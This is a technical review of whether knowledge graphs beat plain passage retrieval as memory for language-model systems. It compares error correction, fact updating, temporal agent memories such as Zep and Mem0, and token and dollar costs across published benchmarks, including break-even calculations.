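Graphs have a clearer advantage once someone has found an error. If the graph lists Spielberg as the director of *Inception*, one edit to the triple corrects every later answer that uses it. In a collection of passages, the same mistake may appear in several documents in different words, and developers have to find each instance. They may also be unwilling to alter a document that someone else wrote.

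In a system like Microsoft's GraphRAG, however, correcting a triple doesn't correct a summary already written from it, which stays wrong until a model rewrites it. If the error came from a source document, or from a model's misreading of one, rebuilding the graph may bring the error back, so developers would have to store the correction separately and apply it again.

A wrong merge of two entities spreads just as widely. If a program merges Jonathan Nolan with Christopher, any answer about either brother may draw on facts about the other. Undoing the merge takes more than one edit, because someone has to use the provenance links to assign each triple to the right brother. Acharya and colleagues matched climate models by the spelling of their names to avoid this risk, because names such as ACCESS-ESM1 and ACCESS-ESM1.5 have similar embeddings.

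### Keeping a graph up to date

Facts also change, so a program that updates a graph has to find the triples that new text makes obsolete. *EMERGE* (Zaporojets, Daza and colleagues, 2025) tests this using the edit histories of Wikipedia and Wikidata from 2019 to 2025. It pairs about 233,000 new Wikipedia passages with 1.19 million changes or confirmations of facts in Wikidata. For example, a passage from January 2024 reports that Adam Peters has joined the Washington Commanders, an American football team. A program should create an entry for Peters, link him to the Commanders, and mark his link to his previous team, the San Francisco 49ers, as outdated.

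They tested GPT-5.1 on a sample of 3,500 passages. In one version, the prompt included the existing triples, entities or relations that the update involved. In the other, a search program supplied 32 candidates from the graph. The table shows the share of expected updates that GPT-5.1 reproduced exactly.

| Task | Given the relevant parts of the graph | Given search results |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize a triple that is already in the graph | 50.0% | 19.3% |
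| Add a triple between existing entities | 39.4% | 12.7% |
| Mark an existing triple as outdated | 37.6% | 12.5% |

The low scores in the last row matter most for correction. Even when the prompt contained the outdated triples, GPT-5.1 marked fewer than two in five of them as outdated. When it had to rely on search, it marked one in eight, and the rest would have stayed in the graph as current facts.

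The test is strict in that an edit with a different but reasonable relation counts as a miss. It is also lenient, because the prompts for GPT-5.1 specified which kinds of update each passage called for, and wrong edits do not lower the score. Zaporojets and colleagues chose not to count wrong edits because Wikidata is incomplete, so an unexpected triple may be true. A company that lets a model update its graph would still need to know how many of the edits are wrong.

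### Memory that tracks when facts were true

Some developers build graph memories for AI agents that work with a user over many conversations. Zep, one of the best-known, uses a graph program called Graphiti that keeps old facts and dates them. *ElephantBroker* (2026) explains that each link has four times: when the program recorded the fact, when it retired the record, when the fact became true, and when it stopped being true. If a user moves from London to Paris in May and mentions it in June, the agent can still tell where the user lived in April. An auditor can also see that the agent answered "London" in late May because the user had not yet mentioned the move. *SodaMem* (2026) presents a similar memory that also requires each fact to have a reference to its source text.

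Dates help only if the answering model receives them. *post-graph-rag* (2026) tested its own dated graph on LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about long conversations. Including the dates in the model's prompt raised scores by 38.4 points on questions about time and by 16.3 points on questions about facts that had changed. This is good evidence that including dates helps, but it doesn't show that they have to be in a graph, since a passage can also include a date.

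There is little independent evidence on whether graph memories handle change better than other kinds of memory. *ATANT v1.1* (2026), a review of memory tests, points out that Zep's own evaluation doesn't score whether a new fact replaces an old one, or whether the system can distinguish current facts from past ones.

Mem0, another memory system, is available with or without a graph, which allows a closer comparison. *TEM* (2026) collects published scores on LoCoMo, a similar set of questions about conversations. With the graph, Mem0's overall score rose from 66.9% to 68.4%, and its score on questions about time rose from 55.5% to 58.1%. On questions that need a single fact, it fell from 67.1% to 65.7%. In a test reported in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026), Mem0 had an F1 of 87.2% without the graph and 86.1% with it, while Zep had 80.2%. That paper promotes a rival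 system, but this gives it no obvious reason to favour one version of Mem0 over the other. Both sets of results suggest that Mem0's graph makes little difference.

*Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) tested Graphiti on 385 cases in which a memory has to update or forget something. Simple stores that keep the original text scored between 82% and 100% in most categories. Graphiti returns facts that a model has rewritten, so it lost some of the exact wording the tests required. It also has no command for deleting everything that matches a description. To remove a wrong fact completely, someone has to find the identifier of the message it came from and delete that message's record.

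## What does a graph cost in tokens, and what does it cover for that cost?

Developers pay once to build a memory, and again each time they use it to answer a question. Building a passage memory requires only embeddings, while building a graph usually also requires a language model to read every passage and write triples. The extra expense is justified only if the graph later makes answers cheaper or better.

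### The cost of building

Language model providers charge by the token, and charge more for text the model writes (output) than for text it reads (input). Chepurova and colleagues compared the average number of tokens three programs use to turn one MuSiQue paragraph into a graph. They put the price of an output token at three to five times that of an input token, so the last column counts each output token as four input tokens.

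| Program | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost in input-token equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikontic | 12,687 | 881 | 16,211 |
| AriGraph | 11,000 | 2,500 | 21,000 |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG | 115,000 | 20,000 | 195,000 |

For Wikontic, the sum is 12,687 + 4 × 881 = 16,211.

Chepurova and colleagues report that Wikontic uses a third as many tokens as AriGraph and a twentieth as many as GraphRAG, but these ratios count only output tokens. When input tokens are included, AriGraph uses about 1.3 times as many tokens as Wikontic, and GraphRAG about 12 times as many. Input makes up 78% of Wikontic's tokens, probably because most of its model calls include instructions and a list of candidates.

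Even the smaller savings may not be real. *AriGraph* (Anokhin, Semenov and colleagues, 2024) gives the same figures for AriGraph and GraphRAG but labels them "per task", not per paragraph. In a question-answering test, a task is presumably one question with all its paragraphs. MuSiQue has 20 paragraphs per question, so Wikontic would need about 324,000 input-token equivalents per question (20 × 16,211), 15 times as many as AriGraph and 1.7 times as many as GraphRAG.

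The size of AriGraph's graphs supports this reading. They average 228 entities per MuSiQue question, and each entity has an average of 3.9 links. Each link joins two entities, so a graph has about 445 links. If AriGraph wrote 2,500 tokens for every paragraph, it would write 50,000 per question, or more than 110 per link, although its prompt limits a triple to seven words. Wikontic therefore probably uses more tokens than AriGraph.

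Fan and colleagues measured the hours and dollars needed to build the memories they tested, using the text supplied with Natural Questions. They used GPT-4o mini to extract and summarize. One of the memories, HyperGraphRAG, allows a single link to join more than two entities.

| Memory | Hours per million tokens of text | Model fees per million tokens of text | Tokens retrieved per question |
|---|---|---|---|
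| LinearRAG | 0.68 | $0 | 4,600 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 1.19 | $2.85 | 3,229 |
| HyperGraphRAG | 1.37 | $3.93 | 1,680 |
| RAPTOR | 1.70 | $6.38 | 814 |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG | 1.72 | $13.19 | 22,160 |

A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, so a small company could afford any of these. GraphRAG's fees would reach about $13,000 for a billion tokens, and changed documents have to go through extraction again. Fan and colleagues don't give figures for plain passages, so their results show what a graph costs to build but not whether it saves anything on each question.

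### The cost of each question

On MultiHop-RAG, Han and colleagues timed passage retrieval and two graph methods, GraphRAG and a triple graph they built with LlamaIndex. The token counts for GraphRAG are for local search.

| Memory | Time to build | Total retrieval time | Storage | Tokens retrieved per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 135 s | 1,724 s | 127 MB | 3,631 |
| Triple graph | 7,702 s | 14,434 s | 117 MB | Not reported |
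| Microsoft's GraphRAG | 5,560 s | 1,249 s | 165 MB | 9,770 |

The triple graph took 57 times as long to build as the passage index and was slower to search. If the retrieval times cover all 2,556 questions, a user would wait about 0.7 seconds per question for passages and 5.6 seconds for triples. Han and colleagues attribute the slower search to a language model that expands the list of entities and a program that then follows links in several steps.

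GraphRAG retrieved its evidence slightly faster than the passage system did, but its local search returned 2.7 times as many tokens for the answering model to process. The extra tokens come from summaries and from descriptions of entities and relations.

In Xiang and colleagues' tests, no graph method used fewer tokens than plain passage retrieval, which averaged 879 per question on the novels. HippoRAG 2 came close with 1,008. HippoRAG used 7,208, GraphRAG's local search 38,707 and its global search 331,375. Figures for the medical questions were almost the same. Elsewhere in the paper, they put global search's prompts at no more than about 40,000 tokens and don't explain the difference, but passage retrieval used fewer tokens on either figure.

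A graph can save tokens compared with a system that rereads everything. Anokhin and colleagues tested this with an AI agent that plays text games and has to remember where it has been. By step 150, an agent that reread its full history used 14,000 input tokens per step, one that used a graph called AriGraph used 6,000, and one that retrieved past observations as passages used 4,000. With output included at the same fourfold price, the graph agent cost about 48% more per step than the passage agent, but it did much better at the games.

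Chepurova and colleagues don't report how many tokens Wikontic uses to answer a question. The number is probably high, because one question can take up to five rounds and 20 or more model calls. Each triple is short, but the instructions in every call also count as input.

### When would a graph pay for itself?

Let *G* and *P* be the costs of building the graph and the passage memory, and let *g* and *p* be the costs of answering one question from each. The graph has paid for itself after *N* questions, where

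*N* = (*G* − *P*) / (*p* − *g*).

The top of the fraction is the number of extra tokens needed to build the graph, and the bottom is the number saved per question. If a graph answer uses at least as many tokens as a passage answer, the graph never breaks even. On the novels in Xiang and colleagues' study, HippoRAG 2 used 129 more tokens per question than passages did, so each question adds to the extra tokens already used to build the graph. If Wikontic's repeated subquestions make its answers use more tokens than passage answers, it has no break-even point either.

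Even a generous saving per question would take many questions to offset the tokens used to build the graph. Suppose triples saved 1,000 input tokens per question, more than Xiang and colleagues' passage system used in total. Wikontic uses 16,211 input-token equivalents per paragraph, so it would need about 16 questions for every paragraph in the collection to make up for them. A company with 10,000 paragraphs would have to answer about 162,000 questions.

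The break-even point can also be calculated in dollars. Suppose the answering model's input tokens cost $1 per million and HippoRAG 2 needed no evidence. It would then save 879 tokens, or about $0.0009, per question. Fan and colleagues' building cost is $2.85 per million tokens of documents, so HippoRAG 2 would break even after about 3,200 questions for each million tokens. If input tokens cost $0.10 per million instead, it would take about 32,000 questions.

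In Han and colleagues' measurements, GraphRAG took 5,425 seconds longer to build than the passage index and saved about 0.19 seconds per search, so it would recover the extra build time after about 29,000 questions. This estimate leaves out the time the model needs to read the longer evidence, which could easily cancel the saving.

Falling model prices don't necessarily make a graph a better investment. If the prices of building and answering fall by the same proportion before the graph is built, the extra cost and the saving shrink equally, so *N* stays the same. If prices fall afterward, only the savings shrink, because the developer has already paid for the graph. If prices halve every year and the number of questions stays constant, total savings can't exceed twice the first year's, so a graph that costs more than that will never pay for itself. Cheaper models do make a graph easier to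 afford for developers who want one for other reasons, such as better answers.

Fan and colleagues argue that graphs remain useful for complex questions when developers can spread the building cost over many uses. This reduces each answer's share of the building cost, but if producing an answer from the graph takes more tokens than producing one from passages, that difference remains. The graph is then worth using only if its answers are better by enough to justify the extra tokens.

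### What the extra tokens buy

Some of a graph's apparent advantage comes from giving the model more text. Han and colleagues tested this by retrieving enough extra passages to match local search's token count. The table shows the results with Llama 3.1 70B.

| Questions in MultiHop-RAG | Ordinary passages | Passages with matched tokens | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 65.8% | 71.0% | 71.2% |
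| Identify something from several articles | 94.9% | 96.0% | 92.0% |
| Compare | 56.3% | 59.6% | 60.2% |
| Order of events | 25.7% | 43.7% | 49.1% |

Han and colleagues' conclusion that their main findings still hold is true for the order of events, where local search keeps a lead of about five points, but its overall lead falls from 5.4 points to 0.2. The researchers ran this test only with GraphRAG, so it doesn't show how triples alone would compare at an equal number of tokens.

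The last column below uses their figures to give a rough estimate of the extra tokens needed for each additional correct answer. It divides the extra tokens per question by the gain in accuracy and does not count the tokens used to build the graph.

| Change from ordinary passages | Extra tokens per question | Gain in accuracy | Tokens per additional correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve more passages | 6,139 | 5.2 points | 117,000 |
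| Use local search instead | 6,139 | 5.4 points | 114,000 |
| Use both | 9,770 | 11.9 points | 82,000 |

Using both is the most efficient of the three, but it also makes the model attempt far more unanswerable questions. Retrieving more passages uses about as many tokens per additional answer as local search and doesn't require a graph, so it is the obvious option to try first.

Sending each question to only one of the two memories uses fewer tokens than reading evidence from both. Han and colleagues had a language model classify questions as requiring either a fact or reasoning, then used passages for the first kind and local search for the second. With the 70B model, this raised accuracy by about one point over the better method alone. Developers still have to build and store both memories.

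Dropping the original text saves very little storage. The embedding model in Han and colleagues' tests produces 1,536 numbers per chunk, which take up about 6 kilobytes at four bytes each, compared with about 1 kilobyte for the chunk's 256 tokens of text. A graph also needs embeddings for its entities, and the triple graph was only 8% smaller than the passage index.

The losses are larger. Even Wikontic's graphs lack some of the answers, and once the text is deleted, a fact missing from the graph can't be recovered. Provenance links no longer lead to a source, and developers can't rebuild the graph when a better extraction model comes out. Anyone who wants checkable answers therefore has to keep the text, even if the answering model never reads it.

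### Is the graph needed at all?

*Is GraphRAG Needed?* (Chen, Razkenari and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of supplying evidence for medical questions, such as which gene has a given function and location. The study used STaRK-Prime, a collection with documents about roughly 129,000 genes, drugs, diseases and other entities. STaRK-Prime comes with PrimeKG, an existing graph of 8.1 million relations, so most of the graph methods needed no extraction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered the questions and listed the entities it chose. The table shows how often the first entity listed was correct.

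| Evidence | First entity correct |
|---|---|
| Documents | 61.5% |
| Documents with each entity's direct relations added | 69.7% |
| PrimeKG's triples only | 13.8% |
| Documents and a graph extracted from them | 56.0% |
| Documents and PrimeKG's triples | 64.2% |
| Agent that searches documents repeatedly | 68.8% |
| Agent that searches documents and PrimeKG repeatedly | 60.6% |

The best result came from copying each entity's direct relations into its document and then using an ordinary passage search. This needs a graph to copy from, but no graph search. Triples alone did very badly, perhaps because the program followed at most 100 paths from each entity, and a common disease can have far more. Answers seem to have been worse with the graph extracted from the documents than with the documents alone. But judging by the scores, the test had only about 109 questions, so a gap of 5.5 points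 is six questions and could be chance.

Chen and colleagues also report cutting token use by 19% to 53%. Each figure compares a system with an earlier version of itself, not graphs with passages, and the 19% figure comes from an agent that uses no graph.

| System | Tokens per question before | Tokens per question after | First entity correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and PrimeKG's triples | 49,100 | 23,000 (−53%) | 64.2% → 63.3% |
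| Agent with documents | 237,000 | 192,000 (−19%) | 68.8% → 63.3% |
| Agent with documents and PrimeKG | 466,000 | 352,000 (−24%) | 60.6% → 62.4% |

Most of the reduction in tokens comes from removing repetition. If a drug and a disease have three relations, ordinary triples state both names three times, while the shorter format states them once and lists the relations between them. The agents also stop storing documents and triples they have already retrieved. The shorter format loses no facts and would help any system that gives triples to a model.

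Adding PrimeKG to the agent nearly doubled its token use. Even after the cuts, the agent with the graph used 83% more tokens than the one without it, with almost the same accuracy. Chen and colleagues give no token count for the simple document searches, so we can't tell from their study how many more tokens the graph agent uses than they do.

Using more tokens to increase coverage did not reliably improve answers either. In one test, the system that combines documents and triples retrieved much more of the graph, which raised tokens per question from 23,000 to 54,300 and the share of correct entities that appeared in the retrieved evidence from 77.5% to 83.5%. But the first entity in the answer was correct less often, falling from 63.3% of cases to 60.6%, and the model listed only 47.9% of the correct entities with the larger search.

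An answer's position in the evidence may explain part of this. The entities the model found appeared, on average, about a tenth of the way through the evidence, while those it missed appeared more than a third of the way through. A larger graph search can therefore retrieve an answer but make the model more likely to miss it.

### Cheaper ways to build a graph

LinearRAG skips the most expensive step, extracting relations. Fan and colleagues describe a program that finds the names in a text with a lightweight tool and links them by meaning. To answer a question, it starts from the relevant names, finds the most important passages and gives them to the model. Building the graph incurs no model fees because it doesn't use a language model, but it still takes about 40 minutes of computing per million tokens.

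For the *Inception* sentence, LinearRAG can link the film and Christopher Nolan to the passage, but it doesn't record that he directed it. There is no triple to read, test against a schema or correct, so a checker has to read the passage, as with ordinary passage retrieval. LinearRAG also finds evidence less well than HippoRAG 2, scoring about 6 to 11 points lower on average across Fan and colleagues' multi-hop tests, depending on how the model searched.

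Developers who want to keep readable triples could cut the cost of building the graph by using smaller models to write them. Chepurova and colleagues suggest training small models on Wikontic's own output to replace some of its calls to a large one, but they have not yet tested this. The small models would also learn any mistakes in that output.
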